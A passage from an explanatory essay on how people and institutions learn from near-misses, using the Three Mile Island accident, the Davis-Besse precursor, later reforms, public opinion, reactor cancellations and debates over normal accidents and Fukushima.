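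This is evidence against the idea that every near-miss makes people careless, but it does not directly test the laboratory findings. Some of the South Carolinians had evacuated and might have concluded that the forecasters were wrong. A participant in the laboratory who hears that her house survived a storm might conclude that her house is safe. Either belief could keep a person at home, but evidence against one is only weak evidence against the other.

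*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent survey that began during a near-miss. Interviewers telephoned residents of areas that might flood while Dorian was approaching Florida as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, and completed 871 interviews between 29 August and 2 September 2019. Dorian never made landfall in Florida. When the researchers questioned 255 of the same households again several months later, people reported less worry about flooding than they had during the threat.

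People had good reason to worry more when a Category 5 hurricane was on the way than some months later, whatever they concluded from escaping it, so a fall in worry is unsurprising. De Wolf and colleagues expected one partly because flooding would no longer be on people's minds. To isolate the effect of the near-miss, they would have needed to know how worried people were before Dorian appeared, or to compare them with similar people whom Dorian had never threatened. Ideally, they would also have observed what both groups did when the next storm came.

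The sample is another reason for caution. Only 12% of those approached took part in the first survey. Almost half of the respondents were 65 or older, compared with about a quarter of the population in Florida's coastal counties, and respondents were also much more likely to have a college degree. The researchers offered $20 for the second interview, and later $50, but reached fewer than a third of the original respondents.

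The survey has one advantage over laboratory experiments in showing what else influences people. Past experience of a flood and the views of friends and family were most consistently related to how people perceived the risk. Experiments that give each person a story to judge alone leave out the influence of friends and family. Dillon wonders which view would prevail if people who felt lucky to have survived a storm talked with people who felt safe because of it. Similar conversations happen after an industrial accident, when few people form an opinion alone.

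Evidence from organisations is harder to get, but NASA keeps records of anomalies in flight. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Peter Madsen and his co-authors used a database of anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. They found that NASA was more likely to recognise near-misses when its leaders stressed the importance of a project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. These records show how engineers behaved on real missions, but they cannot establish cause as firmly as an experiment could. Leaders may stress safety for reasons that also make people more observant, such as a recent accident. Madsen later worked with Dillon and Tinsley on airline records, looking for similar learning from near-misses.

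The effect of harmless near-misses has appeared in several experiments and with several hazards, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one questionnaire. But most of that work comes from the same small group of researchers. Kirshner's studies are the main independent support, and he was mostly interested in when the effect is stronger or weaker.

### Considering the opposite

The remedy Plous discusses is to consider the opposite outcome. Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, had tested a version of it in 1984, again using research on the death penalty. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made little difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. These students no longer favoured the study that agreed with their views.

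The likely reason is that most biased people think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result is a specific task that can reveal a double standard.

Each side needs a different exercise for judging a breakdown that the safeguards contained. A supporter of the design can ask what she would have concluded if the safeguards had failed. If she would have called the failure a freak event and kept her confidence in the design, she cannot claim much support for it when the safeguards hold. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the safeguards are strong and stop 99% of breakdowns, and a 20% chance that they are weak and stop only half. When they stop one breakdown, her confidence that they are strong should rise to 89%, but she should also accept that it would have dropped to about 7% if they had failed.

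An opponent can ask what he would have concluded if there had been no breakdown. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a plant is badly run. A badly run plant has a 30% chance of a contained breakdown in any year, and a well-run one has a 10% chance. If a breakdown occurs, he should raise his estimate from 20% to 43%. If the year passes quietly, he should lower it to 16%. The breakdown should change his estimate much more than the quiet year, but he isn't learning from the record if he treats every breakdown as proof and dismisses every quiet year as luck.

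(These sums leave out catastrophes, which would change the figures slightly.)

Another remedy, stressing how close a near-miss came to disaster, works in only one direction. It may help people who have relaxed too much after a lucky escape, but the opponents Plous studied were already focused on the breakdown, and reminding them how bad it could have been would hardly have corrected them. Asking people to consider the opposite applies equally to both sides, so it is more suitable when nobody yet knows which side is mistaken.

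A supporter and an opponent who both do the exercise honestly can still disagree, because they may start with different evidence about the plant. They also have to choose which alternative to imagine, as with the near-histories of Three Mile Island, and only someone who knows the plant can judge how likely each alternative was.

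## What the official inquiries found at Three Mile Island

The three best-known inquiries into Three Mile Island are called the Kemeny, Rogovin and Senate inquiries. The first was the President's Commission, which reported in October 1979 and was chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* describes its 12 members as coming from all walks of life. In January 1980 Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, delivered a report that the NRC had commissioned, and in June the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear regulation published a third.

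GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, covered eight investigative reports and called the event the most studied nuclear accident in history. Most of the investigators agreed that the causes were a mixture of equipment malfunctions, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. They found it harder to say how much worse the accident could have been.

### The accident, step by step

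The reactor had two separate loops of water. In the first, pumps drove water at high pressure through the core, where it picked up heat, and on to the steam generators. There it boiled the water in the second loop, and the steam drove a turbine. The accident began in the second loop. In a talk printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine as *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny said he had been told that this part of the plant was the same as in any other power station and could just as well run on coal or oil. He also said the cooling towers, which had become the symbol of the accident, were probably the least important part of the plant.

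At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but somebody had left the valves beyond them closed, so no water reached the steam generators until an operator noticed eight minutes later. The delay probably mattered less for the core than for the operators, who had one more problem to work out.

The second loop was no longer taking heat away, so pressure rose in the first. Two safeguards then worked as intended. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the loop, and a few seconds later the reactor shut itself down by dropping control rods into the core, which stopped the chain reaction. But the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

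The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open and water began to escape. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. They left it open because a light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve was not much help either, because it did not say that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

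The falling pressure then started the high-pressure injection system, the emergency pumps that force water into the first loop. The system worked until the operators overrode it, cutting the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure would then be hard to control. The open valve was drawing water up into the tank while steam formed in the rest of the loop, but the operators took the rising level to mean that the loop had too much water. No instrument showed the level in the core itself.

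Other instruments could have shown the operators the leak. But over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

Steam in the first loop made its main pumps vibrate, and the operators switched them off, the last of them at about 5:40. The water around the top of the core then boiled away. At 6:22, more than two hours after the relief valve stuck open, the operators closed the block valve, which stopped the leak. They still did not realise how much water the reactor had lost, so they were slow to replace it.

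The reactor's fuel sat in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods and that the reaction had produced between 1,000 and 1,300 pounds of hydrogen. Some of this hydrogen reached the containment building, where it ignited early in the afternoon and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. The building held, as it could withstand about twice that increase.

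The margin did not come from anyone predicting the hydrogen. When the utility applied for the plant's licence, it maintained, and the NRC agreed, that even after a large pipe break there would be no significant hydrogen in the building for weeks. In the accident, a much smaller leak produced enough hydrogen to burn within ten hours.

Most of the radioactivity that escaped left through the pipes of a system that continually draws water from the first loop and returns it, not through a breach in the containment building. These pipes run into an auxiliary building, where gases came out of the water and passed through filters to the open air. The iodine filters did not perform as designed, apparently because improper use before the accident had spent part of their charcoal. The NRC had waived the required test of one set, and no test was required for the other. On 30 March, the staff deliberately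 caused a major release by venting a tank through a line with a known leak.

By the Commission's figures, the plant released a total of between 2.4 million and 13 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of noble gases. These gases are chemically inert, and the body does not retain them as it does iodine, which collects in the thyroid. Only 13 to 17 curies of iodine escaped. About 7.5 million curies of iodine stayed in the first loop, and another 10.6 million in the water inside the containment building. The impaired filters were only part of the reason so little escaped, because iodine dissolves readily in water and most of it never reached them.

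### Good equipment and human failures

The Commission's best-known finding, which Adams quotes, is that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. In its detailed findings, the Commission said the most important failure was that the operators interfered with the injection system, which would otherwise have prevented damage to the core despite the stuck valve.

An advocate of nuclear power can reasonably take this as praise for the engineering. A relief valve stuck, but the designers had provided a remedy that would have worked. On this view, the weakness was in training and procedures, which a utility can improve without rebuilding the plant.

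A critic can accept the finding and still argue that, because every reactor has operators, the chance that the safeguards fail, q, has to include the chance that somebody switches them off. An engineer who calculated q only from the reliability of pumps and valves would have put it too low, and would have made the same error for any plant whose operators had learned the same rule about the pressuriser.

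The critic's argument is better as a judgement on the reactors running in March 1979. The advocate predicts how the same reactors would perform with better-trained crews. That prediction may be correct, but the accident could not test it.

The Commission itself leaned towards the critic. It used "people-related problems", the phrase in Physics Today's headline, to cover the companies that built and ran the plant and the agency that regulated it, as well as the operators. It thought that the operators had turned an incident into an accident, but traced their actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It concluded that, with so many deficiencies, an accident like this one was eventually inevitable.

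It is also hard to separate equipment failures from human ones. The relief valve's indicator light worked, but a designer had connected it to the signal sent to the valve instead of to the valve itself. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never solved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, and the Commission found that the utility had taken no corrective action. The Commission called all of this human failure, but one could also call it a defective control room, a description that makes the equipment sound much less adequate.

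The operators also stopped the leak by closing the block valve. They closed it late, but no automatic system would have done so. Anyone who blames them for reducing the coolant injection should also credit them for closing the valve.

Rogovin's team similarly thought that the operators had made mistakes, but listed causes outside their control, such as misleading instruments and inadequate training. The team concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management, not hardware. It also judged that the NRC, which had hired it, could not, as then organised, manage a national programme that would keep the public adequately safe. The Senate subcommittee gave broadly the same causes, but paid more attention to the first day's decisions and the plant's recovery.

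GAO adds that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important. The Commission gives the example of licensing reviews, in which the NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and paid too little attention to small leaks. This focus was understandable, since a large rupture empties the loop fastest and seems the harder test. But a large rupture leaves the operators very little to do, while a small leak develops over hours, so they have time to save the reactor but also to misunderstand what is happening in it.

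Not everyone thought the Commission had been severe enough. The consumer advocate Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, accused its members of wording the report carefully to avoid clear answers, and pointed out that the nuclear industry was relieved. The industry's relief is understandable, because although the report condemned the regulator and called for change, one sentence in it cleared most of the equipment of blame.

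### How close it came to something worse

The Commission also tried to work out what would have happened if other things had gone wrong. It concluded in its overview that even if the core had melted down, there was a high probability that the containment building and the hard rock beneath it would have prevented a large release of radioactivity. The members added that this conclusion depended on their assumptions and that they could not be certain of it.

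Rogovin's team calculated that if nobody had closed the block valve at 6:22, a substantial amount of the fuel would have begun to melt within 30 to 60 minutes, and the authorities would have had to evacuate thousands of people, at least as a precaution. But the team also thought that the containment building would probably have survived a meltdown, and that the chance of a catastrophe for the public was small.

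These two conclusions are compatible because they concern different stages of a severe release. For such a release, the leak had to melt the core, the molten core had to escape its steel vessel, and the radioactive material then had to escape the building. Rogovin estimated that the plant was within an hour of the first stage, but it was much further from the last. A writer can therefore alarm or calm readers by choosing which conclusion to quote.

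In 1980, the estimate about the containment building deserved less confidence than the other. Investigators could reconstruct the loss of water from instrument data, much of it preserved by a recorder that NRC rules did not require and that the reactor's supplier had happened to leave in place after the plant started up. Nobody had data from a large reactor whose molten core had attacked its containment building, so the estimate about the building rested almost entirely on calculation.

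### The warning from Davis-Besse

The precursor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, happened on 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, and followed much of the same sequence. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. A false signal disrupted the water supply to the steam generators, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. It then failed to close, in this case because a relay was missing from its control circuit. Pressure fell while the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators, apparently trusting the water level, interfered with the emergency injection.

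The Davis-Besse crew closed the block valve sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island, after about 20 minutes. Their reactor had also been running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel gave off far less heat after the shutdown. The event had no serious consequences.

The people who closed the valve had worked out what was wrong and used a designed safeguard. The low power was luck, as nobody had chosen it to protect the core against a stuck valve. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum, quoted by the Commission, that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel.

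Exhibits from one of the Kemeny Commission's hearings show how the warning moved through the company. Joseph Kelly, an engineer, wrote the first memo in November 1977, about the guidance customers should have on using high-pressure injection. J. F. Walters, who dealt with the plants in service, replied, in effect, that the operators had acted as their training required. This was true, and it was why Kelly was concerned. Early in 1978 another engineer, Bert Dunn, wrote twice to the manager of licensing. Another memo then passed between two other managers, who were worried about the risk of filling the pressuriser.

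In the text printed by the Kemeny Commission (1979), Dunn proposed that operators leave the injection running until one of two conditions held. Either the separate low-pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high-pressure ones for about ten minutes, or the pressure had returned to normal and the water was no hotter than usual. He called the subject "a very serious matter". Neither condition held when the operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow. The injection had started because the pressure was far below normal. If the operators had known and followed Dunn's rule, they would have kept the pumps on, which the Commission found would have prevented damage to the core.

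Two people outside the company had also noticed the danger. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident, and his work went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. Neither the company nor the NRC told the utilities.

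By July 1979, newspapers were reporting that Babcock & Wilcox might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less severe, if it had shared its analyses in time. NRC staff had to answer a question about this claim in a memo, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. The memo's heading refers to the 1977 event as an accident, but its text uses "transient", a neutral engineering term for a disturbance in a plant's operation.

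Mike Derivan had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls recognising the stuck valve from diagrams on the television news on the Saturday after the Three Mile Island accident. He calls the moment gut-wrenching and says he could not believe that the staff at Three Mile Island did not know what had happened at his plant.

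Several engineers took Davis-Besse as a warning within months and said so in writing. They lacked the authority to instruct the operators, and those who had it did not act. Some people probably did relax because Davis-Besse had ended well, but the complacency that Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments does not fully explain what happened.

In both events, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor of this type and the crew interfered with the emergency cooling. Together they are fairly definite evidence about q, the probability that a crew would make this mistake. An observer who began by giving every value of q equal weight would have put the chance of the same mistake at two in three after Davis-Besse and three in four after Three Mile Island. Two cases are very few, but the first did no harm and was available as evidence in 1977.

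The *Reactor Safety Study*, ordered by the Atomic Energy Commission and first released in 1974, estimated how often various sequences of failures would damage a reactor core. It showed that small leaks were much more likely than the large ruptures regulators concentrated on, and could have the same consequences. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island noted that American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident, and that, on the study's figures, an accident like it should have been expected in that time.

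This makes the accident weaker evidence of unknown danger than most of the public thought. Anyone who had believed the study had no reason to raise their estimate of the danger much. But the study's figure was not reassuring, because the roughly 70 reactors licensed in the United States would accumulate another 400 reactor-years in only about six years. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its reviews of reactor designs, so the best available estimate of the danger had little effect on what the agency required.

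### What engineers found inside the reactor

Nobody could look at the core in 1979, so the inquiries had to infer its condition. The Commission thought that parts of the fuel might have reached their melting point. It cited an NRC estimate that anywhere from no fuel to a few tons might have become liquid at lower temperatures by dissolving in molten cladding. It also cited an independent analysis in which Argonne National Laboratory considered such a mixture unlikely to have formed. The Commission found no indication that core material had touched the steel vessel while hot enough to melt it. A study it commissioned estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, and that in the most optimistic case the reactor would return to service in January 1983.

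The reactor never ran again after the accident. In July 1982 engineers lowered a camera into it and saw an empty space about five feet deep where the top of the core had been. In 1985 they got a camera to the bottom of the vessel and found it covered with debris. Later examination showed that at least 45 percent of the core had melted and about 19 tonnes of it had ended up at the bottom of the vessel.

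An international project on the accident was already under way when it became clear that the damage had gone further than anyone had believed. The NRC then asked the NEA, an intergovernmental agency for nuclear energy, to set up a second project to find out how close the reactor vessel had come to failing (NEA, 2020).

The molten material had collected inside the core, within a crust that formed where the material was cooler and had solidified. *Core relocation in the TMI-2 (Three Mile Island) accident*, a technical report from EG&G Idaho, the contractor that examined the reactor, finds the evidence consistent with a sudden failure of this crust and a brief flow that did little or no damage to the structures supporting the core. Reconstructions of the accident put the flow at about 7:45 a.m. on the first day.

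That was more than an hour after the operators had closed the block valve. Rogovin's team had thought that closing it averted a meltdown with 30 to 60 minutes to spare, but a large part of the core melted anyway. When the investigators debated what a meltdown might have done, one had already happened at the plant they were studying.

This strongly supported the view that the accident was a warning. The chain of failures had gone further than the public had been told, and well-qualified investigators who had months to work had underestimated it. Their mistake is a reason to distrust early statements about how far any such accident has progressed, including reassuring ones.

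The discovery that the core had melted also supported the view that the plant's defences had worked. Estimates of the radiation people had received did not change, because they were based on monitors that measured what escaped. The plant had therefore contained a much worse accident than anyone had realised. Many analysts had assumed that a molten core would melt through the reactor vessel, but the vessel at Three Mile Island held nearly 20 tonnes of molten material.

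In the two-factor model, the discovery should raise the estimated chance that a small leak leads to a melted core and lower the estimated chance that a melted core leads to a large release. Whether the estimated total risk goes up depends on which step one knew less about. For an engineer who had assumed the vessel would fail, the second change could easily be larger.

It is less clear how much the vessel's own strength kept it from failing. The second international project cut samples from its steel and found that one patch, roughly a metre across, had reached about 1,100 °C and stayed there for perhaps half an hour. Analysts modelled several ways the vessel might have failed, from the loss of an instrument tube in its base to the collapse of the whole lower end. Some of the calculations implied that it should have come closer to failing than it did. The most likely explanation is that water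 got into gaps between the debris and the steel and cooled both faster than the calculations assumed.

Nobody had designed the vessel to hold molten fuel. It was full of water when the crust broke because the crew had stopped the leak and restored water injection. Its survival is therefore good evidence about a melted core that falls into water, but much weaker evidence about one that falls into a dry vessel. The operators might have had a dry vessel if they had kept trusting the indicator light.

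## Which reading of Three Mile Island prevailed

Regulators and plant owners took Three Mile Island as a warning, and for a time so did much of the American public. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so the slump in orders is weak evidence for the common assumption that investors also took it as a warning. Later writers disagree about how to read the accident, and some nuclear advocates now cite it as a success.

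### New rules for operators

In 1980 the NRC adopted a long action plan, and many of its requirements matched particular failures at Three Mile Island. Owners had to fit an indicator showing whether the relief valve was actually open, and an instrument showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. They had to review their control rooms for defects and add a display that showed the most important safety readings together. Every shift had to include an adviser with engineering training.

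Emergency procedures changed too. The old ones told operators what to do once they had identified the fault, which was little use to a crew with the wrong diagnosis. The new ones started from symptoms, such as the temperature and pressure of the water, so that a crew could keep the core covered before finding the leak.

Adams writes that every plant now has a simulator that copies its own control room, and operators train in it for a week every four to six weeks. New operators also learn how the boiling point of water depends on its pressure. Before the accident, instructors had put more emphasis on never filling the pressuriser. A crew that thought first about boiling could have worked out from temperature and pressure alone that the water in the loop was turning to steam.

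The NRC also began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant. The plans had to cover sheltering and evacuation within about 10 miles, and protection of food and water within about 50 miles. They needed the help of local authorities, who therefore gained some power over whether a plant could open. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that it could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and refused to take part. The utility finished the reactor but never ran it commercially.

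Having an emergency plan does not always mean being prepared. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, cites a study by Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow, who thought Shoreham's evacuation plans rested on such unrealistic assumptions that they were closer to a public performance. He also describes the NRC's guidelines for accidents nobody had anticipated, and says that training in them was voluntary. When an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the NRC still did not require operators to show any knowledge of the guidelines. An audit afterwards found that American plants had largely neglected them.

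The NRC seems to have acted more firmly on the warning about small leaks and confused operators than on the warning about what to do once a core has melted. It did more about equipment. In 1981, for example, it required the owners of some reactors with small containment buildings to fill those buildings with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn there. These rules were all American, and no international treaty followed the accident.

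### Hostages of each other

The Kemeny Commission had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant and compare it with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum. INPO rates the plants and gives the results to their owners in confidence. It also collects reports of faults and passes the lessons to every operator, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

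The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies would submit to this in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about INPO. Nuclear executives believed that the public would not distinguish one reactor from another, so a second serious accident anywhere might close them all. Each company's survival therefore depended on the worst operator in the country, which gave well-run companies a reason to care how badly run ones trained their crews.

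INPO could not close a plant. Much of its influence came from embarrassing chief executives, who met every year and heard how their plants compared. Rees shows the limits of this influence at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. Pressure from other executives evidently works better when a regulator can take stronger action.

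The founding of INPO is better evidence that the industry feared the consequences of another accident than that it had come to think one more likely. An executive might have believed, as Adams does, that the basic design was sound, and still have supported INPO because he feared what the public and the NRC would do after a second failure.

Plants performed better afterwards. *Three Mile Island*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reprints remarks made at a 2004 conference by Jack Devine, an engineer with the company that owned the plant. He said that American reactors were producing a little under 60 percent of their maximum output around the time of the accident and over 90 percent by 2004, which was like adding half as many plants again. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a few percent of its 1970s level. Devine thought one could make a cogent case that the accident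 was the best thing that ever happened to the industry.

Competition probably contributed to these gains along with the accident. By 2004 many owners were selling power in competitive markets, where an idle reactor lost them money. Output is only indirect evidence of safety. A plant that seldom breaks down needs its safeguards less often, but an owner can also raise output by putting off a repair.

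### Polls and the press

In polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*, support for building more nuclear plants fell from about seven in ten Americans in 1977 to under half just after the accident. Some of that fall may have come before the accident, because the polls were two years apart and opposition had been growing through the 1970s. By the early 1980s opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters, and support fell again after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

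In a 1989 article, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined decades of television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns for the story lines that journalists used to make sense of nuclear power. For years the main story line was progress: the atom was a powerful technology that sensible people would develop. When that story line was dominant, journalists paid little attention to the melting of fuel at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966. By 1979 they had others to choose from, and the story line that people had built something they could no longer control became prominent after Three Mile Island.

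The comparison with Fermi is imperfect, since Three Mile Island was a larger accident and its public drama lasted for days. But it suggests that a contained failure becomes a public warning only when people already have a use for one. Gamson and Modigliani also noticed that the idea of progress survived the accident. Its supporters argued that the safety systems had worked despite a string of improbable errors.

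Public opinion on nuclear power was never as firm as the polls might suggest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, reviewed 50 years of research in *Nuclear Cognition* and concluded that most Americans think about the subject only when a pollster asks. According to the review, people take their cue from political elites, and the benefits they expect from nuclear power predict their support better than the risks they see. Over the long run, support has followed worries about energy shortages more closely than worries about safety.

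This explanation fits 1979 poorly. The decade's second oil shock should have made nuclear power more popular that year, but support was much lower in the spring than two years before. The accident must have mattered a good deal at the time, even if scarcity explains more of what happened over the following decades.

The accident may have mattered most to a minority of the public. Roush (1994) argues in *Catastrophe and Control* that technological disasters teach ordinary citizens how a system works and who controls it, and that some of them use this knowledge to demand a say. In 1982, people in three counties near Three Mile Island voted by about two to one against restarting Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted. The vote was not binding, and Unit 1 went back into service in 1985.

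### Orders and cancellations

Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 and no more than a handful in any year from 1975. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) dates the last order to 1978 and adds that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. A shortened and rewritten version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), calculates that 40 percent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

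One of the most important reasons, in their view, was that utilities had planned for demand that never arrived, though they add that nobody has yet measured exactly how much this mattered. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year through the 1960s. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to around 3 percent, but plants already on order kept coming online. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires. They had 27 percent more in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and the figure stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984, so they had no use for new reactors, however safe.

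American interest rates also reached about 20 percent at around the time of the accident, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing for a decade to build a plant. Some builders had started work with only a tenth of the design finished and then had to keep changing it. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 opened the way for independent companies to generate power. The former regulator Peter Bradford, whom Koomey and Hultman quote, thinks this law ended nuclear construction, because investors rather than captive customers now had to bear the cost of a failed project.

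The accident can't have caused the cancellations made before 1979, but the dates alone don't show how many of the other 60 percent it caused. The case for blaming the accident is weak for new orders, because utilities were placing hardly any by then, and stronger for plants already under construction. The fastest-built plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years, but the fastest of those begun in 1973 and 1974 took considerably longer. These later plants would have been partly finished when the new rules arrived after the accident. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Utilities with too much capacity might also have slowed construction because they didn't need the electricity soon.

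Costs also rose and schedules slipped in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years. These countries offer the closest available comparison for what might have happened in America without Three Mile Island.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the other side in a working paper. They start from an American goal of 1,000 reactors by the year 2000 and argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the fleet. They estimate that nuclear power could otherwise have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions by displacing fossil fuels. But by 1979 the utilities that would have had to pay for those reactors had stopped ordering them. The fleet also kept growing for a decade after the accident, from around 70 reactors to more than 110, as builders finished those already under way.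 The estimate may be a fair measure of what the country lost by not building reactors, but it doesn't isolate the loss caused by the accident.

Three Mile Island did give investors something new to worry about. According to Devine, a misdiagnosed leak wrecked a reactor core in two hours and 20 minutes. The containment building protected the neighbours but not the owners' investment. An investor could accept everything Adams says about public safety and still decide that a reactor was a bad investment. Utilities already had several reasons not to build, and the accident added another, which is a much smaller role than the popular story gives it.

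### Whether the accident was normal

Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he drew from Three Mile Island, is the most pessimistic academic account of the accident. He argued that accidents are to be expected in systems that, like nuclear plants, are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the operators cannot see and the designers did not plan. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. As Roush explains, Perrow thought that adding backup devices often makes such a system less predictable, since each device is one more thing that can fail or mislead.

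Some invented numbers show how very unlikely events could add up. Suppose that a million combinations of small faults could each wreck a reactor, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any year. No engineer would worry about any one of them or be able to list them all. But a single reactor would have an accident about every 1,000 years, and a fleet of 100 about every ten years.

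Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff could solve the problem. A complex system needs staff on the spot to use their judgement, while a tightly coupled one needs them to follow central instructions at once. He thought an organisation could not do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to do both. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Such "high-reliability organisations" follow the chain of command in routine work, but when trouble develops, the person who understands it best takes over, whatever their rank. These organisations also train constantly and treat small errors as signs of larger ones.

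This answers Perrow's claim that nobody could organise such work. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the researchers chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. High reliability is also expensive. Diablo Canyon had more than seven times as many staff and outside consultants as a fossil-fuel station of similar output, according to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* in The New Atlantis, which also warns that past success can make people complacent. Koomey and Hultman's list of the industry's embarrassments includes the discovery in 1981 that Diablo Canyon's builders had reversed some pipes and largely disabled its protection against earthquakes. An organisation that has improved so much since then can presumably get worse again.

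Hopkins, the sociologist who wrote about Texas City, made a different objection in 2001, arguing that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He attributed it to ordinary causes, such as poor maintenance, bad training and managers who did not pass on warnings, which investigators also find behind accidents in much simpler systems. On this view, a company can prevent such accidents by managing its plants better.

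Hopkins's argument about this accident is stronger than Perrow's. Perrow's theory requires an interaction that people could not reasonably have foreseen, but engineers in three organisations had foreseen this one, and Dunn had written a rule for handling it. Perrow's defenders can still answer that investigators will always find an ignored memo after an accident, because large organisations produce so many memos. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) makes the related point that although the police might have prevented any particular crime, nobody concludes that they could prevent all crimes.

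Perrow and Hopkins can therefore both be partly right, since each accident may be preventable even though some will happen anyway. They agree that Three Mile Island was a warning but disagree about whether the danger was in the technology or its management. If Hopkins is right, reforms like INPO's should steadily lower q, the chance that the safeguards fail. Perrow would expect the reforms to stop lowering q at some level that nobody can calculate in advance.

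### How Fukushima was kept apart from other reactors

After Fukushima, regulators and governments had to explain why reactors they had called safe had melted down. Downer focuses on these explanations more than on the accident. He asks how people could go on trusting calculations that put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 100,000 per reactor per year, and he finds four arguments used to defend them.

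The **interpretive defence** is that nothing really failed. Engineers design a plant to survive a flood of a certain height, and if a higher one comes, they can say that their calculations never covered it. Soon after the Fukushima accident, the American Nuclear Society suggested that it "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of the disaster. Whenever a containment building holds, an observer can make a milder version of this defence by saying that the plant as a whole worked as designed.

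The **relevance defence** is that the failed plant was unlike the others. Commentators pointed out that Fukushima's reactors were old, or blamed Japanese regulators. Downer replies that there were 32 reactors of the same design around the world, and that countries have long explained each other's accidents this way. According to Soviet accounts, an accident like Three Mile Island could not happen in the Soviet Union because Soviet standards were higher. After Chernobyl, Western experts blamed Soviet practices.

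The **compliance defence** is the argument that the calculations were sound but somebody broke the rules. The **redemption defence** is the argument that the calculations were wrong but experts have now corrected them. The NRC used something like the redemption defence in 2011, when it found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators and began changing them. In 2012 it licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the changes it was still working out, although its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against.

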